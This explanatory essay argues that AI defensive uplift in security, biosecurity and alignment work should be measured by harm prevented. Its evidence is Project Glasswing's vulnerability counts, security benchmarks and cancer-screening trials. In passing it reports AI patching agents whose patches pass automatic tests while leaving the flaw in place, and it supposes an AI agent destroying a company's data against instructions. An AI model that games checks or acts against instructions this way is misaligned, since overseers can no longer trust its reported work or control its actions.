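# Measuring AI's Defensive Uplift by Harm Prevented Rather Than by Output

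## What defensive uplift is, and the steps from a finding to a prevented incident

Defensive uplift is how much more protection defenders have with an AI system than they would have without it. The defenders may be a software company looking for security flaws in its own code, a firm that checks orders for synthetic DNA, or researchers trying to make AI models behave as intended. AI systems now do much of this work, and the organisations that run them usually report its volume. One large example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started in April 2026 to give selected organisations a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also runs its models over open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By November 2, 2026, that scanning had produced 37,966 findings and 629 fixes that Anthropic (2026) knew of. Neither number measures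 how many attacks the work prevented.

A list of findings is task output, which is anything the AI system itself produces, such as reports, candidate flaws, alerts, patches and research results. Output is easy to count because whoever runs the system has a record of it. Any benefit comes later and elsewhere, on a hospital's server or in a bank's payment system, and consists mostly of things that do not happen. People who study attackers have found the same gap between output and effect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of what a model can do leave out whether real attackers could use the capability in practice, and how much damage would follow if they did.

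### Uplift and the counterfactual

In AI safety, "uplift" more often refers to what attackers gain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Defensive uplift is likewise the marginal advantage defenders gain over the tools and people they already had.

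That margin depends on a counterfactual: what would have happened without the AI system, all else equal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition of a treatment effect, which is the difference between an outcome under treatment and the outcome for the same unit without treatment. No one can observe both states at once, so researchers estimate the effect from a comparison group. In terms of losses over some period,

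*U* = *L*₀ − *L*₁

where *L*₁ is the loss with the AI system in use, including any harm that the defensive work itself causes, and *L*₀ is the loss there would have been without it. Suppose a hospital group loses $2 million to cyberattacks in a year in which it uses an AI defence tool. Its *L*₁ is $2 million. Its uplift could be zero or $8 million, depending on an *L*₀ that never occurred.

The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, when access to AI may change nothing or make performance worse. Defensive uplift can likewise be zero, or negative if a faulty patch or a flood of bad reports leaves defenders worse off.

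"Without the AI system" also needs a definition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes studies that compare people who have AI tools with people who have only basic internet access. Some studies try to limit the second group to the online resources of 2023, because search engines and web pages now contain so much AI-generated text. Measuring uplift for a software team in late 2026 requires a similar choice of baseline. Without Anthropic's restricted model, the team would probably use a public one, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, acknowledges that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. The restricted model's uplift is smaller when compared with a public model than with no AI at all, and the smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding who may use the restricted model.

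Occasionally we know what would have happened without a given finding. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found several entries in Anthropic's public record where the patch came out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In a case involving OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report, so Anthropic's finding, though real, was not needed for the fix.

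### From output to harm avoided

Six steps connect what an AI system produces to the harm it averts. They become harder to count further down the chain.

| Step | Meaning | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Task output | What the AI system itself produces | Whoever runs the system |
| Verified finding | A reported problem that a person or an independent test has confirmed | Reviewers and maintainers |
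| Fix | A change that removes the problem at its source | Maintainers, and outsiders where the code is public |
| Installed fix | A fix that has reached the systems in use | Vendors and network scanners, in part |
| Prevented incident | A harmful event that would have happened without the defensive work and did not happen | Nobody directly |
| Harm avoided | The loss that prevented or reduced incidents would have caused, minus harm from the defence itself | Nobody directly |

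One example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic said in May that Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Glasswing, had found the flaw and built a working attack. An attacker could have forged the certificates that identify genuine websites and put up a convincing copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

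The first losses occur during verification. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produces, before anybody checks it. Some candidates are wrong. Others are real but of little use. Anthropic's "true positives" include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. In the wolfSSL case, the working attack left little doubt that the bug was real.

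A verified finding becomes a fix only if someone has time to write one. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that a patch can also introduce a new flaw. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, those fixes never appear in Anthropic's public record.

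Then users have to install the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee wide installation. A library like wolfSSL requires an extra stage, because device makers must first build the new version into their own products and send customers an update. Many organisations are slow to install updates even when they are ready. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. AI may speed up this stage less than it speeds up the search for flaws. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) observes that deployment takes coordination across teams and care to avoid breaking things.

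An installed fix prevents an incident only if somebody would otherwise have exploited that flaw successfully. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled attackers have been far scarcer than vulnerable companies, and that attackers leave a target alone when the expected return does not cover the cost. If so, many fixes repair flaws that nobody would have tried to exploit. But Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attacks much cheaper. If they are right, a fix that would have prevented nothing in 2023 may prevent a lot in 2027, so an estimate of its value has to include a forecast of what attackers will do.

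Some incidents also do far more harm than others. A fake bank website might deceive one customer or ten thousand, and the bank might recover some of the money. If a fix blocks one route, attackers may use another, in which case the fix has at most delayed the incident.

### How a software flaw is reported, numbered, patched and attacked

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Someone who finds one and wants it fixed normally tells the maintainer or vendor privately and doesn't publish the details while they prepare a patch. For some of its findings, Anthropic first has one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write the report. Most of the findings Anthropic had reported by November 2, 2026 (3,225 of 5,087) went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

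Most publicly known flaws get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish the records, ideally when the flaw first becomes public. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a number is "reserved" while details are missing, "rejected" if the entry is unsuitable, and "disputed" if the vendor challenges it. CVE numbers let people be sure they are discussing the same flaw, but they are a poor unit for counting because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without any public notice, and a single finding can have more than one number. For example, one of Anthropic's findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has two.

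Private reporting comes with a deadline because a vendor under no pressure may leave a flaw open indefinitely. The usual limit has been 90 days, after which the finder publishes whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, has followed a "90 + 30" rule since 2021: the vendor gets up to 90 days to fix the flaw, and users get another 30 days to install the patch before the details are published. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets for flaws the company reports from January 1, 2027: 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for the rest, and seven days for any flaw attackers are already using.

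Zero-day exploitation is the use of a flaw before its public disclosure. N-day exploitation is its use afterwards, where *n* is the number of days since disclosure. Many people, including Anthropic, also call the flaw itself a zero-day if the software's developers did not know of it. Finding and fixing a flaw early prevents zero-day attacks only if an attacker had found the same flaw or would have found it.

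N-day attacks are different because the fix itself can help cause them. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and an attacker can work backwards from the change to the flaw. Language models have made this so fast that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats zero time between patch and attack as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She uses "patch gap" for the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. During that gap, the fix can raise the danger for everyone who has not installed it, so the chain treats a fix and an installed fix as separate steps.

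### The same question in biosecurity and alignment research

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens to help prevent an attack or accidental release. An AI screening tool flags sequences, and reviewers confirm that some are dangerous. The fix may be better screening software, which protects people only once the companies are running it. But a flagged order may come from a vaccine laboratory, and a customer refused by one company may buy from another, so the number of flagged orders doesn't measure how many outbreaks were prevented.

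Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. When an AI system does this research, its output is experiments, papers and proposed training methods. Other researchers may reproduce a result, and developers may then adopt the method in models that people use. This could prevent an incident such as an AI agent destroying a company's data against instructions. Whether the research prevented it depends on how the model would have behaved without the method, and on whether human researchers would soon have found the same method.

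### Why an avoided harm is always an inference

An attack that never took place leaves no traces. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the project's warnings were overblown. That may be right, but the record would look much the same if the flaws had been dangerous and the fixes had arrived in time. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers used comparable flaws that nobody had found early.

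The harm prevented is hard to measure even when the attack is visible. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account. The harm prevented was $1.5 million only if the bank's ordinary checks would have let the payment through and the bank could not have recovered the money.

Attack totals for whole countries or industries are also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a rise in recorded attacks could mean that AI is helping attackers or just that detection has improved. A defensive tool that detects more attacks can therefore raise the recorded total even as protection improves. Any figure for harm avoided thus requires a comparison, either with similar systems that lacked the tool or with an estimate of what attackers would have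 done.

### Who needs the measurements

AI companies need measures of defensive uplift to decide who may use models that are also useful to attackers. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access for vetted security teams and, in the same announcement, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing. It said the number of severe vulnerabilities among its verified findings was likely an undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). "Impact" here refers to a number of flaws. Anthropic supported the safety of the decision with tests of its safeguards, but a count of flaws is a weak measure of the benefit that wider access would bring.

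People who set safety thresholds for AI models lack a model of defensive uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-assisted attacks and sets defensive uplift to zero, so its estimate is an upper bound. The paper calls a matching model of defensive uplift "necessary work, not an optional extension".

Funders have to choose which step to pay for. At its launch in April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. If a shortage of maintainers' time is now holding up fixes, additional money may do more good if spent on that time than on further scanning, but funders can't tell how much more without estimating the harm avoided.

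Security teams cannot patch everything at once, so they need to know which fixes matter most. Existing rules rank flaws by past attacks or severity scores, which are available early but are only rough substitutes for the harm a fix would prevent. According to NIST, the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, gives priority to flaws in the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and aims to process them within one business day of listing. Anthropic puts critical and high-severity flaws first.

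## Choosing what to count: findings, fixes or prevented incidents

The usual units for measuring defensive uplift are findings, fixes and prevented incidents. They differ in how soon they can be observed, how close they are to actual harm, how easily they can be inflated and how much they vary by chance, and none does well on all four criteria.

### What each unit is good for

Findings arrive within hours and in large numbers. CyberGym, a set of security tests from 2025, used two OpenAI models to search 431 open-source projects for new flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which yielded 22 confirmed flaws, and GPT-4.1 caused 16, which yielded seven. These counts made it possible to compare the two models' capability without waiting for anyone to install a fix.

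Findings are also the easiest unit to inflate, sometimes by accident. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 with a final between seven autonomous systems for finding and fixing flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes one system that broke down and produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Findings can also be undercounted. Shadowsocks, a program in the final, contained five flaws in the same function that differed only by line number, and several systems merged them into one. Since a single patch could repair all five, counting them as one flaw or as five was defensible.

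Counting fixes filters out many trivial findings, because a fix in an open-source project means that a maintainer who knows the code has looked at the report and decided it justified a change. Fixes also come soon enough to guide a programme, often within weeks, whereas it takes far longer to learn whether attacks have declined. But maintainers are short of time, so a tool could become twice as good without the number of fixes rising.

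Defenders want to prevent incidents. Preventing one hospital shutdown may be worth more than a thousand fixes in code that few people run, and a count of fixes would not show the difference. But serious incidents are rare, so totals vary widely by chance. Suppose a group of organisations suffers an average of four serious breaches a year, each independent of the others. With no change in its defences, the group would still have two or fewer in about 24% of years, so one such year would be weak evidence that a new tool had halved the rate. Estimates of prevented incidents can also be inflated, because whoever makes them chooses how many incidents to assume would have happened otherwise.

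### Surrogate measures and the Prentice condition

A surrogate measure is an early, observable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Doctors track blood pressure, for example, because strokes may take years to appear. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for when such a substitute is good enough. Let *Z* record whether a group received the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and

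P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Once we know the surrogate *S*, knowing whether the group had the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome *Y* any better. The treatment affects *Y* only through *S*.

For a software team, *Z* is access to the AI system, *S* might be the number of installed fixes, and *Y* is the loss from attacks. The condition holds if two teams that each have 200 installed fixes can expect the same losses, even though only one had the AI system.

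The number of fixes is an unreliable measure of prevented harm if the AI system changes which flaws get fixed. Suppose a team installs 100 fixes a year, and five of them close flaws that attackers would have used. An AI system adds another 100 fixes, mostly in rarely used code, and only one of those closes such a flaw. At the old ratio, ten of the 200 fixes would be useful, but only six are, so the number of fixes has doubled while the benefit has risen by a fifth.

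The condition also fails if the AI system affects losses in ways the count doesn't capture. For example, maintainers who spend their time checking AI reports may neglect other security work, and attackers may learn of a flaw from its patch.

A strong correlation between fixes and losses doesn't prove that fixes are a sufficient surrogate for losses. Companies with large security budgets probably install more fixes and also suffer fewer breaches, but extra fixes from an AI system might do little for a company with a small budget. Testing properly whether a surrogate is sufficient requires data on the outcome itself, which the surrogate was supposed to replace. People can still improve a surrogate without proving it sufficient, by counting installed fixes rather than findings and giving more weight to flaws that attackers are likely to use.

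### When detection rises and deaths do not

South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows how badly a detection count can mislead. The national cancer screening programme that began in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound examinations became widespread and doctors found many small tumours. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, report that the diagnosis rate in 2011 was 15 times that in 1993, while mortality remained stable.

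They attribute the combination to overdiagnosis, which is the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. This differs from a false alarm because the tumours were real cancers. Overdiagnosis can also harm patients, because most people who have thyroid surgery need replacement hormones for life. An analysis of more than 15,000 Korean surgery patients found that 11% had underactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis (quoted from the paper in Lumley, 2014, *What overdiagnosis looks like*).

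Diagnoses later fell, from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found no matching change in deaths over that period. But according to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea*, mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, and doctors may have overlooked some high-risk patients. If researchers divide deaths by the number of patients, part of such a rise can come from the calculation itself, because diagnosing fewer harmless cancers leaves a sicker group of patients. Some of the earlier detection may still have saved lives, but the number of diagnoses was a poor measure of how many.

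The software counterpart of overdiagnosis is finding a real flaw that no attacker would ever have used. Verification does not screen out these findings, because it establishes only that the flaw exists. Such flaws may be common, given how few of Anthropic's CVEs VulnCheck found attackers using.

Lead-time bias is a separate error that occurs when earlier detection lengthens the time between diagnosis and death without delaying death. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70. He survives for three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, and for seven if screening finds it at 63. Screening therefore raises the five-year survival rate for patients like him from zero to 100%, even though they still die at 70.

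A security team can overstate the harm it prevented when it reports how much earlier it found a flaw. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in March that the maintainers' own tests would have caught in May. Finding it early prevents harm only if waiting until May would have let an attack succeed. CyberGym reports that ten flaws found by AI agents had gone unnoticed for an average of 969 days. That figure measures how old the flaws were, not how much longer they would have stayed open. In CyberGym's comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both models found four of the same new flaws, so either model alone would have been enough to find those four.

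### A screening trial that went beyond detection

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, was designed to measure more than the number of cancers found. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. The AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

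Overdiagnosis could also increase detection, so the trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Finding more harmless tumours does little to lower this rate, because few of them would have been diagnosed in that time without screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse than the standard, but did not show that it was better. The news site ecancer nevertheless wrote that the technology "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following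 years. The trial included more than 100,000 women but only roughly 175 interval cancers, too few to distinguish a 12% fall from chance.

Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at or between screenings, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity, because it adds to the cancers found at screening. If the AI group's rate of cancers found between screenings had matched the control group's, its extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

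Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been caught at the next screening round anyway, and others may never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48. Counting interval cancers is still an indirect way to measure deaths, but it is better than counting detections.

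A software company could similarly count the flaws that outsiders report, or that attackers use, in code its AI system has already scanned. If the system reported more trivial bugs, its number of findings would rise, but outsiders could still discover serious flaws it had missed. The count depends on how hard outsiders look, so the company would need to compare it with the count for similar unscanned code over the same period.

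### What security benchmarks reward

Most published scores for defensive AI come from benchmarks, and these cover only the early steps between output and harm avoided. Wang and colleagues (2025) drew the 1,507 tasks in *CyberGym*'s main test from 188 projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and it succeeds if it produces an input that reproduces the flaw, typically by crashing the program. This measures part of verification, since somebody else has already found the flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 51% of tasks with one attempt each, and Claude Mythos Preview in 83%. Wang and colleagues report that scores correlate strongly with the ability to discover new flaws. That supports using the scores to compare models, but the test doesn't measure whether models can fix flaws.

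*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) values findings and fixes in dollars. It tested whether AI agents could detect, exploit and patch 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Among the models of early 2025, the best agent at detection succeeded in 12.5% of tasks, worth $3,720. Two agents each patched 90%, worth $14,152 and $14,422.

A bounty reflects what an organisation was willing to pay for a report, so important flaws generally count for more than they would in a plain total. But the price also depends on the organisation's budget and does not estimate the losses an attack would cause, a limitation the benchmark paper acknowledges. Large awards can dominate the total. The two best patching agents each fixed 36 flaws, but each agent's fixes combined were worth less than half of the largest bounty in the set.

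The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded fixes more heavily than findings. In the final, a proof of a flaw earned one to two points and a patch three to six, with faster submissions earning more. Correctly judging whether an automated alert was genuine earned half a point to one point. Systems could earn up to seven more points by correctly grouping the proof, patch and alert for one flaw, and could lose up to seven for a wrong grouping. The organisers based these weights on how much developer time each submission would save or waste. They also cut the scores of inaccurate systems, but a system that was right half the time lost only 6%.

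The weights made a large difference to the ranking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to the winner's 79.6. But it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its system, a failure that a count of findings would not have shown, and it finished sixth.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the final's 63 synthetic flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The contest measured verified findings and fixes, but it could not measure whether anyone installed the fixes for these flaws, because the organisers had created the flaws for the contest and no one was running the altered code. The systems also found real flaws. DARPA initially counted 18 and 11 patches, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

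Rewarding patches can inflate results in a different way. A patch can stop a crash and pass a project's tests while leaving the underlying flaw in place, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop may run. Zhang, Park and colleagues tried two patching agents on the contest's flaws and had experts check the results. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 53 patches passed every automatic check, but only 33 were correct. For the other agent, 57 passed and 31 were correct. A programme that relies on automatic tests could therefore overstate its fixes by more than half. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the contest's organisers checked patches by hand after the final.

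The choice of unit also affects cost figures. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this was the cost per success of any kind, including proofs and judgements of alerts. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by the 43 patched synthetic flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, a figure that is higher partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

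A combined score can be a poor measure of what it was meant to reward, as an earlier DARPA contest shows. The Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, rewarded systems for finding, exploiting and patching flaws while keeping services running. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that this entry would have finished third.

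A test's starting point matters as much as its endpoint. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 920 past flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 patched 87.1% of them when given a proof of the flaw. When given only the code, it found and fixed some flaw in 65.9% of cases, and the particular flaw the researchers had chosen in 22.2%. The researchers count fixing any real flaw as a success, which is reasonable for a general search. But if attackers already know about a particular flaw, fixing a different one nearby gives little protection.

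Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, came closer to measuring prevented incidents by including live attackers. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes, in which two teams of AI agents defended identical machines while attacking each other's. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. In 23.9% they also kept the service fully available, and in 15.2% they did both and kept the attackers out. Attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. The basic patching rate was clearly higher than this, but neither of the two stricter rates differed significantly from it. Even the 15.2% includes matches in which the attackers would have failed anyway, so it is not a rate of prevented incidents.

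Success in a contest does not guarantee that a system will be used. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI Cyber Challenge finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects by March 2026. The teams first had to adapt their systems to real flaws and make their reports readable for people. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organisations.

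Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching vulnerabilities, the top three models on November 5, 2026 were within three percentage points: Wonder at 80.36%, GPT-6 Sol at 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.86%. The research group Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated. Those benchmarks didn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

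### Matching the unit to the decision

The right unit depends on the decision. Someone choosing between models needs quick results from tests run under equal conditions. Equal conditions matter because, in Shi and colleagues' tests, removing a $10 spending limit per task raised Claude Opus 4.6's find-and-fix rate from 37.9% to 62.6%, which is more than the difference between many models. A programme manager can wait a few weeks for better evidence, while a government or funder judging public benefit needs an estimate of harm, even if it is late and uncertain.

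| Decision | Main unit | Why it fits | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Verified findings and expert-checked fixes on the same tasks | Results come quickly and in large enough numbers to compare | Equal budgets, duplicate findings, and scores close to the maximum |
| Running a programme | Installed fixes, weighted by the likelihood of attack | The count shows whether the work reaches users, soon enough to change course | Serious flaws that outsiders later find in scanned code, and the maintainer time spent |
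| Judging public benefit | Prevented incidents and harm avoided, given as a range | These describe what the public gains | The comparison behind the estimate, and whether installed fixes make it plausible |

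## Tracing findings to verified and installed fixes

To count installed fixes, a programme needs a ledger that records when each finding was reviewed, reported and fixed, and when the fix was installed. The conversion rate for a stage is the number of findings that reached it divided by the number that reached the stage before. A low rate can mean that many findings were wrong or that nobody has had time to deal with them, so readers need to know which findings each rate covers.

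Project Glasswing is a useful example because Anthropic publishes counts for several of these stages. The counts cover only the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By May 2026, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The count in May 2026

On May 22, Anthropic published these figures, mostly for flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage | Count | Conversion rate |
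|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% of candidates |
| Checked by a person | 1,752 | 28.2% of those rated high or critical |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | None: includes unchecked flaws |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

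Each of the first five counts is a subset of the one above it, so their rates are valid, but the rates measure different things. The 28.2% reflects how much time reviewers had. The 90.6% is how often the model had found a real flaw, and the 62.4% is how often it was also right about the severity.

About 175 of the 530 reported flaws had not been reviewed, so the 530 are not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review, and they received these with only the model's own severity rating. Anthropic had reported about 355 reviewed flaws, roughly a third of the number confirmed.

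The 75 patches amount to 0.3% of the 23,019 candidates, but this figure mostly measures the backlog, because more than nine in ten candidates had not yet had an outside review. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 flaws and projected that nearly 3,900 would prove high or critical. This projection assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing cases, the rate will fall.

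Mixing severities also changes the patch rate. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by the same date and knew of 97 patches, or 6.1%. Subtracting the high and critical flaws leaves 1,066 less serious ones, of which maintainers had patched 22, or 2.1%. A programme that starts reporting more minor flaws will therefore see its overall rate drop even if maintainers fix the serious ones as fast as before.

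### From May to November

The all-severity figures are the ones to use from here on, because Anthropic has published them for the same stages since May. The latest count is from November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Valid | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
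| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reported) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

The proportion of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, while the proportion that maintainers had acknowledged fell by about a fifth. Reviewers worked faster, but the number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed still rose from 21,119 to 31,590. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

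Anthropic also publishes a list of individual findings, which it calls its disclosure ledger. An entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. For many of the 7,349 entries in the November ledger, readers can see little more than a hash, a status and some dates, though VulnCheck describes all of the entries as "made public".

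*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the entries down into 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn, 217 fixed and 193 not yet reported.

### The dispute over the number of fixes

The small number of patches drew early criticism. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details.

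Anthropic gave three reasons in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without a public notice, so Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those patches and probably misses some. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle.

The first reason was sound at the time. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who tracks the project, reports in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that when he checked in June, only ten findings with unpublished details had passed the 90-day mark, and another 168 would reach it within a month. By November, however, maintainers had known about every flaw in the May count for at least 164 days.

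VulnCheck's main complaint is that Anthropic's totals do not match. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September and 629 in November, while its ledger showed 202 fixed in September and 217 in November. VulnCheck used the ledger and concluded that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard showed 208 more patches over the same period.

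KIberblick compared the two counts and treats the 217 as part of the 629. The dashboard figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Part of the gap may come from the delay between a patch and the publication of details, generally 45 days under Anthropic's 2026 policy. Garrity also found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so a change in its count between two dates partly reflects when Anthropic updated its records.

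VulnCheck is right that Anthropic should explain the difference, but the dashboard figures contradict its claim that fixes have stalled. The two records nearly match on the number of reports. The ledger's 4,866 reported and 217 fixed entries add up to 5,083, while the dashboard shows 5,087. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as KIberblick points out, ends its article by advertising its products. That may explain the sharp tone, though the individual numbers it quotes are accurate.

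### The dispute over accuracy and severity

Outside firms have reviewed about 17% of all candidate findings and judged 94.2% of those valid. That figure includes known bugs and bugs that maintainers will not fix, because the firms give their verdicts before maintainers have seen the reports. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable but slow indicator of impact.

VulnCheck finds it odd that this rate rose while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. An intermediate count partly supports that suspicion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) records that by August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576. By November 2 the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone could not explain this, even if every new finding was valid, so Anthropic or the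 firms must also have revised or removed some earlier results.

Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise from two duplicates in September to more than 1,600 in November is evidence of double counting. VulnCheck misreads it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. By early October Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but its November total for such reports was only 3,225, because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Up to a third of the reports sent by early October may therefore have been repeats or mistakes. The 37,966 candidates may contain many more repeats, since two different crashes can come from the same flaw.

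Claude and maintainers also disagree about severity. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it assesses a flaw.

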